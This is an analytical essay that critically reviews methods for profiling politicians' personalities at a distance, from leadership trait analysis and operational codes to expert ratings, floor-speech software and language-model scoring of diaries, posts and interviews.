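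Müller and Ehrnst cite work by Michael Young, who helped develop the software, showing that cumulative trait scores settle after roughly 20,000 to 40,000 words. Hermann's minimum of fifty answers comes to only 5,000. The speeches Müller and Ehrnst collected average about 2,600 words. At that length, the fisheries minister's forty speeches would easily be enough, but her dozen interviews, which Hermann would prefer to use, might well fall short.

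Müller and Ehrnst also take Young's result as confirmation that the traits themselves are stable, but it is weaker evidence than that. A running average of almost anything changes less as more words are added, because each new speech makes up a smaller share of the total. The average would stabilize even for a leader who changed manner with every audience.

In their tables, the complexity scores of each of the three party leaders they profiled had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10 across speeches. Leaders in the reference group differ from one another by only about 0.06. One speech therefore reveals very little about where a leader stands among other leaders, although an average over fifty speeches can be fairly precise.

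Speech scores can change when a speaker takes office. In *Pre- to Postelection Shifts in Presidential Rhetoric* (1981), Philip Tetlock hand-coded American presidents' speeches for integrative complexity, which measures how far a speaker distinguishes viewpoints and connects them. Complexity rose sharply after candidates took office, perhaps because they had simplified their speeches to win votes, or perhaps because the job forced them to think about trade-offs. Either way, a profile based on campaign speeches would have been misleading about how the same person spoke as president. Scores can also change after major events. *Stability and Change in Belief Systems* (Renshon, 2008) found that George W. Bush's scores for political beliefs shifted after the attacks of September 2001.

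Hermann defends the method by arguing that variation in a leader's scores is informative. She advises analysts to break the scores down by topic, audience and period, and to treat the differences as part of the profile. A minister who sounds more flexible before fishermen than before parliament may really be more flexible with fishermen, which a negotiator would want to know. But unless the analyst has said beforehand which traits should stay stable, both steady and shifting scores support the method.

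### Speechwriters, parties and translators

The oldest objection to leadership trait analysis is that leaders don't write their own speeches. Defenders reply that leaders choose their writers, review the drafts and have to live with the result, and that the method was designed for interviews. The point about interviews is weaker now because much current research uses speeches. Müller and Ehrnst used party convention speeches and press conferences, reasoning that far-right leaders tend to avoid interviews with journalists. They transcribed the words from video instead of using the published text. This captures improvised remarks, but it can't separate the speaker's language from the writer's.

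If speechwriters distorted the scores badly, prepared and spontaneous remarks by the same leader would differ. Around 2000, political psychologists made that comparison for Ronald Reagan, the elder George Bush, Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton, with mixed results. How far the two kinds of remark differed depended on the president and on the trait. More recently, leaders' speeches at the United Nations General Assembly, which are about as scripted as political speech gets, turned out to be highly comparable in their psychological vocabulary with media interviews. (That comparison used dictionaries for the Big Five, so it bears on LTA only indirectly.)

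If a leader's speeches and interviews match closely, the speechwriter may have captured the leader's way of thinking, or the leader may have learned the party's lines well enough to repeat them to an interviewer. Ministers rehearse for interviews and sometimes answer several different questions with the same sentence, so their interviews are not unguarded evidence of character.

Role is a bigger problem than authorship because it affects what leaders say even when they write every word themselves. A study by Müller and Ehrnst gives some idea of the size of this effect. They scored 283 speeches from 2011 to 2024, nearly 733,000 words, by Marine Le Pen in France, Giorgia Meloni in Italy, Alice Weidel in Germany and 21 men from their parties. Each woman scored at least one standard deviation above the average for world leaders on distrust of others, but the men were also 0.5 to 1.25 standard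 deviations above it. So roughly half of each woman's excess distrust was common to the men in her party.

The most obvious explanation for part of the excess is the party's platform, since a party that campaigns against immigrants and elites will produce distrustful sentences whoever is speaking. The rest may be personal, or it may come from being the party's main speaker, whose job is to lead the attack. Müller and Ehrnst prefer a gender-based explanation, in which women in very male-dominated parties are under pressure to show toughness and so intensify the party's style. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

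Müller and Ehrnst describe the gaps between the women and their male colleagues as comparatively small, but that depends partly on how they scaled them. They seem to have divided these gaps by the wide spread among individual speeches, but used the much narrower spread among leaders' averages for the comparison with world leaders. If the narrower spread is used for both, the women are about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations more distrustful than the men. Gaps of that size aren't small, and they allow individual differences a larger role than the headline finding does.

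To their credit, Müller and Ehrnst set out what they expected for each trait before presenting the scores, and some expectations failed. They expected all three women to score high on in-group bias, as theories of populism suggest, but none did compared with world leaders. Other expectations would have been hard to disprove. For example, they gave one reason why populists should score high on belief in ability to control events and another why they should score low, predicted "moderate to high" scores, and counted two average scores as support.

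Translation can also affect scores. Profiler Plus reads English and German, so Müller and Ehrnst translated the French and Italian speeches with DeepL, a machine translation service, and their checks found no significant effect on the results. An analyst working with a smaller language would have to check again, because a few common words can dominate a trait score. For example, if the software translates a minister's habitual filler word as "definitely", her complexity score will drop a little each time she uses it.

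### Public words and private records

Even a leader who writes every speech personally may be putting on an act. The best way to find out is to compare the leader's public and private statements, and most such comparisons have used operational code analysis. An operational code is a set of beliefs about politics and about what kinds of action work. The political scientist Alexander George set it out in 1969 as a list of questions for an analyst to answer by reading. Others later turned it into a counting procedure, the Verbs in Context System. For each verb in a speech, the coder notes whether the actor is the speaker's own side or someone else, and whether the act is cooperative or hostile.

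The two resulting scores that matter most here are the image of others and the image of self. The image of others is the share of other people's acts that the speaker describes as cooperative minus the share described as hostile, so it runs from -1 to 1. If the minister describes 40 things that foreign governments have done, 25 of them cooperative and 15 hostile, her score is (25 − 15) ÷ 40, or 0.25. The image of self is calculated the same way from what she says she and her own government do.

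Researchers have used such scores to explain policy. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) derived the beliefs of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton from their public speeches and related those beliefs to how they managed foreign conflicts. Such work makes sense only if public speeches reflect what presidents believe, or at least what they are prepared to act on.

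John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings, so his private and public statements can be compared. *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) scored his public statements and newly released private material from the crisis of October 1962, and found evidence that he was belligerent in private at first. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October but said nothing about them in public until the 22nd. An analyst in Moscow scoring his speeches would have had nothing to score on the subject in the days when he was closest to ordering an attack.

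In *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009), Renshon also compared Kennedy's public and private words, but judged the public ones a reasonable guide to what Kennedy believed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a president may express much the same general outlook on and off the record but keep his first reaction to a shock private.

Saddam Hussein was a harder test, because critics of speech coding would expect a secretive dictator to be the least sincere speaker. He too recorded his meetings, apparently to hold his ministers to their promises. After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured about 2,300 tapes on which he was a main participant. Political scientists used Profiler Plus to code 58,000 words of his private talk and 330,000 words of his public speeches and interviews from 1977 to 2000. They scored his images of self and others, his belief that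 he could control events, and his conceptual complexity, first for all topics together and then separately for the United States, Iran and Israel.

In thirteen of the sixteen comparisons, Saddam's private score fell on the same side of the world leaders' average as his public one, and the two scores were usually within one standard deviation of each other. He described a hostile world in public and in private. The most consistent difference was in complexity. He spoke in absolutes to crowds and with more nuance to his colleagues. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that dictators' public statements are just a performance.

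The exceptions came mostly in his talk about the United States, the subject American analysts cared about most. In public, Saddam's image of his own side's conduct towards America scored 0.37, which means about 68 percent of the acts he described were cooperative. In private it scored -0.14, or 43 percent, a gap of more than three standard deviations. He also portrayed the Americans as more hostile in public than he did among his advisers. A sceptic would have predicted both differences.

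The American figures may not be reliable, because the private sample on that subject was only about 7,000 words, well below the length at which Young found that scores become stable. The private samples on Iran and Israel were no better. Most of the private text also came from a published selection of transcripts, whose editors had picked out discussions of national security and cut rambling passages. Saddam may also have been performing for his ministers, who had good reason to fear him, because he wanted to keep them afraid.

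The comparison also needs a baseline. Saddam had started two wars against his neighbours, so it was predictable without software that he would score as hostile in both public and private. A harder test would use the shuffled-profile idea, mixing up the public scores of several hostile leaders and checking whether Saddam's private scores are closest to his own public ones, which they might not be for complexity.

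### Checks against people and events

Comparisons of public and private speech use only leaders' own words, but Hermann tested her profiles against other people's assessments. For 21 leaders, she derived ratings of leadership style from the profiles and compared them with ratings by journalists and former government officials who had met or observed the same leaders. The two sets of ratings correlated at .84 on average.

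If that figure means what it appears to mean, it is far above the .30 to .55 typical of people who know each other. Both sets of ratings would also have to be extremely reliable, because the product of their reliabilities would have to be at least .71.

The .84 average may partly reflect traits that most leaders share. An average over leaders suggests that Hermann calculated one correlation for each leader, across all the rating scales. Nearly every head of government is energetic, confident and fond of influence, so ratings of almost any two leaders would correlate across the scales. Hermann's ratings of one president might have correlated with the journalists' ratings of a different president at, say, .70, in which case knowing the particular man would have added little. She also knew whom she was rating, as anyone reading a president's interviews would, so the president's reputation may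 have influenced her ratings. These problems don't show that the profiles were wrong. Repeating the study with names removed where possible, and comparing her ratings of each leader with the journalists' ratings of other leaders as a control, would show how much of the .84 was about the individual.

The American psychologist David Winter measures three motives by counting images of achievement, affiliation (the wish for close and friendly relations) and power per 1,000 words. To check this method against events, he scored presidents' inaugural addresses. Presidents who used more power imagery were more likely to take the country into war and to be rated highly by historians, while those who used more affiliation imagery were more likely to conclude arms-limitation agreements. Inaugural addresses are among the least spontaneous speeches presidents give, but Winter argues that presidents take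 great care over them, so the images that survive all the drafts are ones they want. However, there have been only a few dozen presidents, and Winter already knew the outcomes he was trying to explain.

The profiles of the elder Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev were a better test, because they contained predictions. Around 1990 Winter, Hermann, Walker and the psychiatrist Walter Weintraub each applied their own method to the two men's public words. They published the portraits in 1991 as *The Personalities of Bush and Gorbachev Measured at a Distance*, and later that year published a short article on how accurate the predictions had been. Post's centre never did this publicly. The portraits described both leaders as caring more about achievement and affiliation than about power, so the four researchers expected them to seek agreement and avoid using violence to get their way.

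They were right about arms control. In November 1990 the two leaders signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and in July 1991 they signed one cutting long-range nuclear weapons. But the two governments had been negotiating both treaties for some time, so a newspaper reader would have expected the same.

Other events fit less well. In January 1991 Bush went to war with Iraq, and in the same month Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania, although Gorbachev denied giving the order. Winter's theory can account for Bush's war, because it holds that people with a strong affiliation motive are warm towards those they see as similar to themselves but can become prickly and defensive with those who seem different or threatening. If the researchers had named Iraq in advance as the sort of opponent who would provoke this reaction, they would have had a striking success. Stated only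 as a general rule, the theory allows a leader high in affiliation to make peace with one adversary and go to war with another, and the analyst can tell the two adversaries apart only afterwards.

Two leaders are too few to establish a success rate. If other researchers had also published predictions and checked them later, there would by now be hundreds of scored cases, and it would be much easier to settle whether speech coding predicts anything.

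### Agreement with the method

Large datasets have made another kind of validation simple to run, but its results are easy to misread. In *Predicting the leader's blueprint*, Bouare (2025) used seven machine-learning algorithms to predict 14 trait scores in PsyCL from features of the leaders' language. The best results appear impressive, with predictions accounting for 69 to 90 percent of the variance in the scores (correlations of about .83 to .95). Bouare concludes that computation could complement traditional assessment, making it more consistent and possibly less biased.

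But PsyCL scores are calculated from the words in the speeches, using formulas that Schafer and Lambert publish. An algorithm that predicts such a score from the same leader's language has learned much of the formula from examples, and it could do this just as well if the formula had nothing to do with personality. For example, a fisheries minister might get a low score for complexity because her speechwriter often uses the word "absolutely". A good algorithm will also give her a low score, and so agree closely with LTA, even if she is very open-minded.

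A language model's scores for politicians' sentences can be misread in the same way. If they match those from Profiler Plus, an office could reasonably save money by using the model instead and expect much the same numbers, perhaps even for languages that Profiler Plus can't read. But the match and Bouare's result would both be the same even if LTA were wrong about every leader in the dataset. A test of accuracy needs a criterion from outside the transcripts, which the program and the model could both fail to match.

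## Ratings by experts and voters, and what politicians say of themselves

The obvious way to check a profile against evidence from outside the transcripts is with a standard personality questionnaire, but top leaders almost never fill one in. Researchers have instead asked experts to answer on a leader's behalf, persuaded less prominent politicians to answer for themselves, and used software to estimate the answers from speeches.

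Self-ratings and ratings by others measure slightly different things, as Joly and Hofmans (2023), in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts*, explain. Simplified, the idea is:

self-rating = trait + identity + error

rating by others = trait + reputation + error

Identity is how the fisheries minister sees herself. Reputation is the impression of her that other people share, including stereotypes and ideas her press office has spread. Her self-rating and other people's ratings can both be wrong, but both partly reflect the trait, so agreement between them is better evidence than either alone.

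### Experts and voters as judges

The best-known expert ratings cover American presidents. In 2000, Rubenzer and two colleagues had historians and biographers fill in a Big Five questionnaire about the presidents. Wyatt and Silvester (2018), in *Do voters get it right*, report that presidents who were rated more conscientious also ranked higher for historical greatness. However, they warn that people tend to credit successful leaders with the traits of an ideal leader. A biographer who knows that a president won a war may call him disciplined for that reason.

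Expert surveys now cover many living candidates. In *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, Nai (2019) used a survey in which more than 1,000 experts, about eighteen per election, rated 122 candidates in 55 national elections. Candidates the experts saw as conscientious, open or psychopathic did better in the elections, and those they saw as extraverted did worse. Nai treats the ratings mainly as measures of perceived personality, which suits a study of elections.

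To find out how far individual experts agree, Joly and Hofmans asked eleven Belgian journalists and academics in April 2018 to rate Donald Trump on a 60-item questionnaire. All eleven regularly commented on American politics, and seven completed the ratings. One of the others declined because they thought a non-psychologist was not competent to rate anyone's personality. Trump should have been an easy subject, since few politicians have spoken unscripted for so many hours.

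Joly and Hofmans measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters give identical answers and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least .80 and consider .667 the lowest acceptable value. Alpha was .71 for agreeableness, .53 for extraversion, .47 for both openness and neuroticism, and .31 for conscientiousness.

Some of these low figures overstate the disagreement. Alpha compares the differences between raters with the differences between questions, so it falls towards zero when every question gets much the same answer. Suppose seven experts all give the fisheries minister 4 or 5 out of 5 on every question about her energy. They agree that she is energetic, but if the 4s and 5s fall at random, alpha will be about zero. This probably happened with the questions on Trump's activity level, where alpha was .03. Joly and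 Hofmans write that the experts "differed tremendously", yet the answers had a standard deviation of only 0.74 points, the second smallest among the thirteen narrower traits in the study. The answers on orderliness varied much more, and alpha was .23, so that disagreement looks real.

Averaging also helps. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

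Joly and Hofmans report a related measure, by which a single expert's reliability on conscientiousness was .32. The formula gives .77 for the average of seven such experts and .89 for eighteen. Joly and Hofmans don't dispute this, and they accept that researchers can measure reputations reliably. They worry about people who hear only one or two commentators. An analyst who telephones one country specialist is in the same position.

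But averaging removes only the errors that experts make independently. Suppose a trait has a variance of 3 across a group of ministers, the reputations that experts share add a variance of 1, and each expert's private errors add another 1. If these parts are unrelated, two experts' ratings will correlate at (3 + 1) ÷ 5, or .80, and the average of a great many experts' ratings will correlate with the real trait at √(3 ÷ 4), or .87. If the trait instead has a variance of 1 and reputation adds 3, the experts' ratings will still correlate at .80, but their average will correlate with the real trait at only √(1 ÷ 4), or .50. The two cases could not be told apart from the experts' ratings alone.

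Experts who follow the same news coverage will know a politician by much the same reputation. Joly and Hofmans suspect this explains the agreement on Trump's intellectual interests, where alpha reached .91 even though outsiders can't easily observe the trait. A language model trained on the same coverage could reproduce the consensus without adding independent evidence.

Shared politics can cause the same problem. In 2018 Wright and Tomlinson collected ratings of Trump and Hillary Clinton from 360 American voters and compared them with ratings from an earlier expert survey. Wright told PsyPost that the experts' ratings resembled those of Clinton voters and that the experts leaned heavily to the left. Politics may have biased the experts, but it is also possible that Clinton voters happened to judge Trump accurately.

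Other results are mixed on whether raters' politics bias their judgements. Joly and Hofmans cite *Personality on the Hill* (Rice, Remmel and Mondak, 2020), in which experts rated US senators, as one of the studies that found such bias. They also cite a 2021 study by Nai and Maier, in which experts' ratings depended less on ideology than laypeople's did. Dutch experts in that study gave a more consistent picture of Trump than American experts did, whatever their own preferences, and Joly and Hofmans chose Belgian experts for much the same reason. However, foreign experts see less of the politician and rely more on secondhand reports.

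Researchers could measure political bias in the ratings without knowing the politicians' true personalities. They would need left-wing and right-wing experts to rate politicians of both parties on a trait such as agreeableness. If each camp rated its own side more favorably than the other camp did, the size of the gap would show how much politics was affecting the scores. Researchers could not make this comparison with a panel drawn entirely from one camp, however large.

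Voters are worse placed than experts to judge a politician's personality. Wyatt and Silvester cite research by Caprara and colleagues in which voters tended to see their own traits in candidates of the party they preferred. They also reduced a politician's personality to roughly two dimensions, friendliness and energy. Voters' ratings are a sensible criterion for a study of public image, but a profile of the minister that matched them might capture only her popularity with her own supporters.

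### Politicians on themselves

Self-reports avoid bias from the experts' own politics, but few politicians will give them. When Dietrich and colleagues sent a Big Five questionnaire to American state legislators, between 17 and 26 percent responded, according to *Talking Heads* (Ramey, Klingler and Hollibaugh, 2015). The answers were strongly flattering, with legislators rating themselves unusually high on all five traits (counting emotional stability rather than neuroticism), as the same three political scientists note in *More than a Feeling* (2014).

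Some of this may be true, since people who enjoy meeting strangers and can keep to a schedule are more likely to run for office and win. 119 members of the Italian parliament described themselves as more extraverted and more agreeable than members of the public described themselves, but a questionnaire can't show how much of the difference was self-promotion. It would do little harm if all politicians exaggerated equally, but some exaggerate more than others, and the least agreeable may exaggerate most because they have the most to hide.

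Wyatt and Silvester had unusually good access to 138 British local politicians, who were attending a government-sponsored programme for people thought likely to reach senior posts. The politicians answered a 240-item Big Five questionnaire and could ask colleagues to rate their work anonymously, which 755 colleagues did. The colleagues rated performance rather than personality, such as whether the politician coped with the demands of the job or was comfortable with financial reports. Their ratings therefore can't confirm the self-reports, but they do show whether the self-reports are related to how colleagues see the politicians' work.

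The links were modest. Politicians who scored one standard deviation higher on conscientiousness received resilience ratings about 0.37 standard deviations higher, with other factors held constant. More agreeable politicians won a somewhat larger share of the vote (0.26), but colleagues rated them lower for analytical skill (-0.25) and for representing people (-0.22). Neuroticism, openness and extraversion had no reliable effect, so the study did not replicate the link between neuroticism and lower resilience ratings that Silvester, Wyatt and Randall had found earlier. The finding on votes also did not generalize to Belgium, where Joly and others found that less agreeable politicians had more electoral success and longer parliamentary careers.

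There are also reasons to treat the British figures cautiously. Wyatt and Silvester report an average of 9.47 colleagues per politician, which implies that only about 80 of the 138 politicians had any ratings, and they used a statistical method for missing data to keep the others in the analysis. The colleagues agreed only weakly with one another. A single colleague's rating had a reliability of about .17, which the averaging formula raises to about .66 for the average of nine or ten ratings. The four links they report come from thirty tests (five traits against six outcomes), and chance alone would make one or two of those tests look significant.

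Wyatt and Silvester checked for self-flattery with a short scale that measures the tendency to give socially approved answers. Controlling for it did not remove the links between traits and outcomes, but the scale's reliability was only .55, so it could easily have missed much of the flattery. Honest answers would have made the training more useful to the politicians, but as rising politicians on a programme for future leaders, they also had reason to present themselves well.

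Finland's military records avoid both low response rates and campaign habits. The armed forces test conscripts' cognitive and non-cognitive abilities, the latter with a kind of personality test, usually years before any of them stands for office. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues compared the results of men who later became local and national candidates with those of the general population. Unsuccessful candidates did better than the population on average, and elected politicians did better still. The records cover only men, and a conscript who hopes to become an officer may also flatter himself, though not to win votes. A researcher who could match these tests with the same men's later speeches would have a rough standard for checking profiles built from the speeches.

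### Scores from speeches in Congress

Ramey, Klingler and Hollibaugh thought surveys of legislators would not work, so they turned to speeches. They used software that other researchers had trained on about 1.9 million words of writing and about 100,000 words of recorded conversation, all from people whose personality scores were known. The software counts dozens of features, such as long words, first-person pronouns and expressions of anger, and combines them into Big Five scores using weights learned from the training data. Ramey and colleagues used it to score each member of the House of Representatives in each year from 1996 to 2014, based on their floor speeches.

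In leadership trait analysis, Hermann decided from theory which words mark a trait, whereas the software learned its weights from people who had taken a test. In the terms of the lens model, that test measured the criterion, but not for politicians. The accuracy of the software's scores for politicians therefore depends on whether words that go with conscientiousness in a laboratory essay also go with it in a speech on the farm bill.

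Ramey and colleagues try to reassure readers by showing that legislators and essay writers use categories of words at very similar rates, with a correlation of .99. But some categories are common in all English and others are rare, so almost any two large collections of English text would correlate highly. The correlation doesn't show that the words reveal the same things about legislators as they do about essay writers. For example, a legislator who often says "will" may be a planner or may be describing what a bill will do.

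Once a member had spoken about 5,000 words in a year, the margin of error on their score was around 0.15 points either way on a seven-point scale. The median member spoke about 11,000 words. The margin comes from randomly resampling each member's sentences, so it reflects the scores' reliability, not their validity.

Ramey and colleagues relied on what they call indirect checks of validity, comparing the scores with how liberally members voted. Members with high openness and agreeableness scores tended to vote more liberally, and those with high conscientiousness and emotional stability scores more conservatively, as earlier research on the public had suggested. This gives the scores some support. Members with high extraversion scores also tended to vote more liberally, the opposite of what one earlier study of the public had found, though the earlier evidence on extraversion was mixed and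 Ramey and colleagues had made no prediction for it. All five traits together accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in voting. Ramey and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores do not simply measure ideology, but the figure would also be low if the scores were mostly noise.

Their second check was whether the scores correlated with the language one would expect from each trait. For instance, members with high openness scores used more long words, and those with high agreeableness scores used fewer angry words. But the software calculates the scores from features like these, so the check is circular, like Bouare's predictions of trait scores from leaders' language.

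Ramey and colleagues answer the speechwriter objection by pointing out that few members employ professional writers, and that scores for prominent members, including two who became Speaker, barely moved over the years. The second argument is much weaker than it looks, because their method would make the scores look stable even if a new speechwriter had greatly changed a member's speeches. To keep a single year's business from distorting a member's score, they replaced each year's raw score with the average of the member's raw scores from all other years. For a member who served eighteen years, each published score is therefore an average of seventeen raw scores, and any two published scores have sixteen of those in common. If the raw score had jumped by a full point from one year to the next, the published scores for those years would have differed by only about 0.06.

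None of these checks compares a member's score with a human reader's judgement of the same member. A reader with the transcripts could at least say whether the software had wrongly counted a quotation, a tribute to a dead constituent or a passage of legal drafting as a sign of temperament. Ramey and colleagues suggest using expert ratings of presidents to retrain the software on political language, which would also have provided such a comparison.

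Instead, the published version, *Measuring Elite Personality Using Speech* (2016), claims that text is better than surveys because personality affects which legislators respond. The evidence comes from responses to a questionnaire on policy positions that a voter-information group sends to candidates. In the working paper, members two standard deviations below average on emotional stability had about a 30 percent chance of ever having answered it, compared with 53 percent for those two standard deviations above. If the speech scores are valid, this is a problem for surveys. But the argument assumes that they are valid, and a flaw in surveys would not make them accurate. Researchers have still gone on inferring legislators' traits from their speeches. *Your network is your net worth* (Kalli, 2025) does so to study whether senators' personalities affect the profits on their stock trades.

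### Remote ratings beside self-reports

Researchers still need to collect both remote ratings (from people or software) and self-reports or ratings by close colleagues for the same group of politicians. None of the studies of experts, questionnaires or floor speeches described here reports a correlation between remote Big Five profiles and self-reports from the same politicians. Hermann's comparison of her profiles with ratings by people who had met the leaders is a partial exception, with the weaknesses already described. Wyatt and Silvester recommended that future studies measure both remote profiles and self-reports.

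Such a correlation would distinguish the two cases that expert agreement can't. Suppose that self-reports are the sum of the trait and identity, and that identity has a variance of 1. If the ministers' traits have a variance of 3 and their reputations a variance of 1, the experts' average should correlate with self-reports at .75. If those two variances are swapped, the correlation should be about .35, even though the experts agree with one another equally well in both cases.

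Wyatt and Silvester's study contains a crude version of the comparison. They showed headshots of 135 of their politicians to 526 people online, who recognised none of them. Politicians who looked more competent won more votes, but colleagues did not rate them as more effective. Looking competent was also correlated with the politicians' self-rated conscientiousness, which Wyatt and Silvester call a possible "kernel of truth". A guess about competence covers less than a profile, though, and any profile made from forty speeches ought to do better than a stranger's guess from a photograph.

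A weaker test is possible with US senators and doesn't need their cooperation. Experts have rated them, Kalli has scored their speeches, and *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* reports virtues and vices coded from the nonverbal behaviour of 151 senators, which, unlike a speech, can't be written by someone else. Where these datasets cover the same senators and similar traits, a researcher could correlate them. Poor agreement would show that at least one of the measures was inaccurate. Close agreement would not prove that any of them was accurate, since all three could reflect the same public performance.

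Company executives would probably make better subjects for the full comparison. Many take personality tests and are rated by colleagues as part of their training, and chief executives of listed companies regularly answer analysts' questions on recorded calls. Executives' ratings from colleagues can also be compared with firmer outcomes. Wyatt and Silvester cite evidence that such ratings correspond to measures such as production, revenue and profit. They also cite evidence that chief executives' faces are more closely related to their selection and salary than to their firms' performance. The main obstacle is confidentiality, because the employer or the consultant holds the test results. If several hundred executives agreed to release theirs, someone who had never seen the results could profile each executive from the calls alone.

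## Tests of models on people whose personality was measured

Researchers have run this experiment on ordinary people, who are much easier to recruit than executives. Volunteers fill in a Big Five questionnaire and provide something they have written or said, such as a diary or social media posts. A language model rates each person on the five traits from that text, and the researchers correlate its ratings with the questionnaire scores. The model usually works zero-shot, meaning it gets instructions but no worked examples or task-specific training. Because the volunteers are private citizens, the model almost certainly has no information about them beyond the text, so recall of training data is unlikely to inflate the results.

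These tests still score models against people's self-reports. If a volunteer has a flattering self-image, a model that describes the volunteer more accurately will score worse than one that reproduces the self-image.

### Human judges, older software and Facebook posts

Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, combined earlier studies of how well people and computers judge personality. Across 30 samples and 24,124 people, correlations between human judges' ratings and self-reports ranged from .38 for neuroticism to .57 for openness. For computer predictions from digital data, the overall correlation across 42 studies was .30. Meta-analysts usually correct such figures for unreliable measures, so the raw correlations were probably a little lower. The programs in this kind of research typically learned from data on large numbers of people whose personality scores were known.

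Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, got about the same result from general-purpose models without any such training. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates, roughly 3,400 words, from each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The average correlation between the models' estimates and the questionnaire scores was .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4. Software trained on the same kind of Facebook data had earlier averaged .37.

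Both models are now obsolete and the posts date from 2007 to 2012, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But most of the correlations were close to their maximum well before the models had read all 200 updates. If the same is true of speeches, an analyst who has forty of the fisheries minister's speeches may gain little from another forty. The models also rated women as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable than men, while on the questionnaire women scored higher only on agreeableness and neuroticism. Within each sex the models ranked people about equally well, so this bias matters mostly when comparing a woman with a man, such as the minister with her male predecessor.

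Newer models have not done noticeably better with Facebook posts. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italian users. The ratings, averaged over both models and both years, had correlations with self-reports ranging from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness. These figures appear to be corrected upward for the unreliability of the questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait. For agreeableness, the correction raises the correlation from .14 to .24.

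### Diaries and interviews

The most favourable results come from more private material. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used daily video diaries from one group and recordings of spontaneous thoughts from another. Seven commercial models scored the transcripts for the Big Five. Wright and colleagues report that the scores agreed with self-reports about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better, and did as well as or better than software built for the purpose. The seven models' average scores agreed best with self-reports. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

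*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, reports that the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than ratings by friends or family do. It also notes that the study did not test the models against friends or family, so the comparison relies on figures from other studies of other people, who may have been easier or harder to judge. The sample was small, with a little over 160 people across both groups.

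*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) describes the diaries in more detail. Each evening, 108 people spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event, including how they had behaved and felt. They averaged fifteen entries of 120 words, or about 1,800 words per person. In this second study, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the entries for psychological problems instead of the Big Five. The models' average scores correlated with people's own daily reports at .32 to .61, depending on the problem, with a mean of .42. With 108 people, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of .42 runs from roughly .25 to .56. The diaries and the daily reports covered the same two or three weeks, so some of the agreement may reflect how people were doing at the time rather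 than a lasting disposition.

Models did much worse with interviews. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with interviews of 555 American adults and analysed the 518 who had completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The interviewers asked about the previous day, a hardship in the person's life, and recent good and bad events. Transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words. The study tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. The highest correlation with the questionnaire scores was .25, which GPT-4.1 mini reached for conscientiousness. For extraversion, which people usually judge easily, all four models' correlations were close to zero or slightly negative.

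The text preparation could have caused some of this. Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and a standard list of common words, including "I" and "not", from the transcripts before giving them to the models, so "I was not nervous" would become "nervous". But in a follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in, and it did no better. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on interviews paired with the right scores, which greatly improved its results on three of the five traits.

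The table gives the correlations with self-reports for openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N). The figures from Marengo and colleagues are the corrected ones, and the last row comes from the second of two training runs.

| Study | Text | Model | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | GPT-4, zero-shot | .33 | .26 | .32 | .32 | .29 |
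| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, zero-shot | .31 | .23 | .27 | .24 | .18 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Interviews, common words removed | GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | .02 | .25 | .04 | .13 | .07 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews, conversational form | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | -.03 | .16 | -.09 | .07 | -.03 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | -.14 | .72 | .17 | .63 | .40 |

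### Why the results disagree

The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because the interviews were longer than the diaries. Privacy explains only part of it. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) gave GPT-4o essays by 2,347 students who had spent twenty minutes writing down whatever came into their heads. These essays are close to the spontaneous thoughts that Wright and colleagues recorded, but Piastra and Catellani's best correlations on any material were between .25 and .29, about the same as for Facebook.

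The number of occasions probably matters more, because a two-week diary includes good days and bad ones, while an interview covers one afternoon. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a student who described a week of sorority recruitment, full of dinners, dancing and new friends. GPT-5 mini rated her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but she had rated herself at 2. The model's explanation, printed in *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), includes a caution that recruitment week strongly shapes behaviour and mood, but the score was still high.

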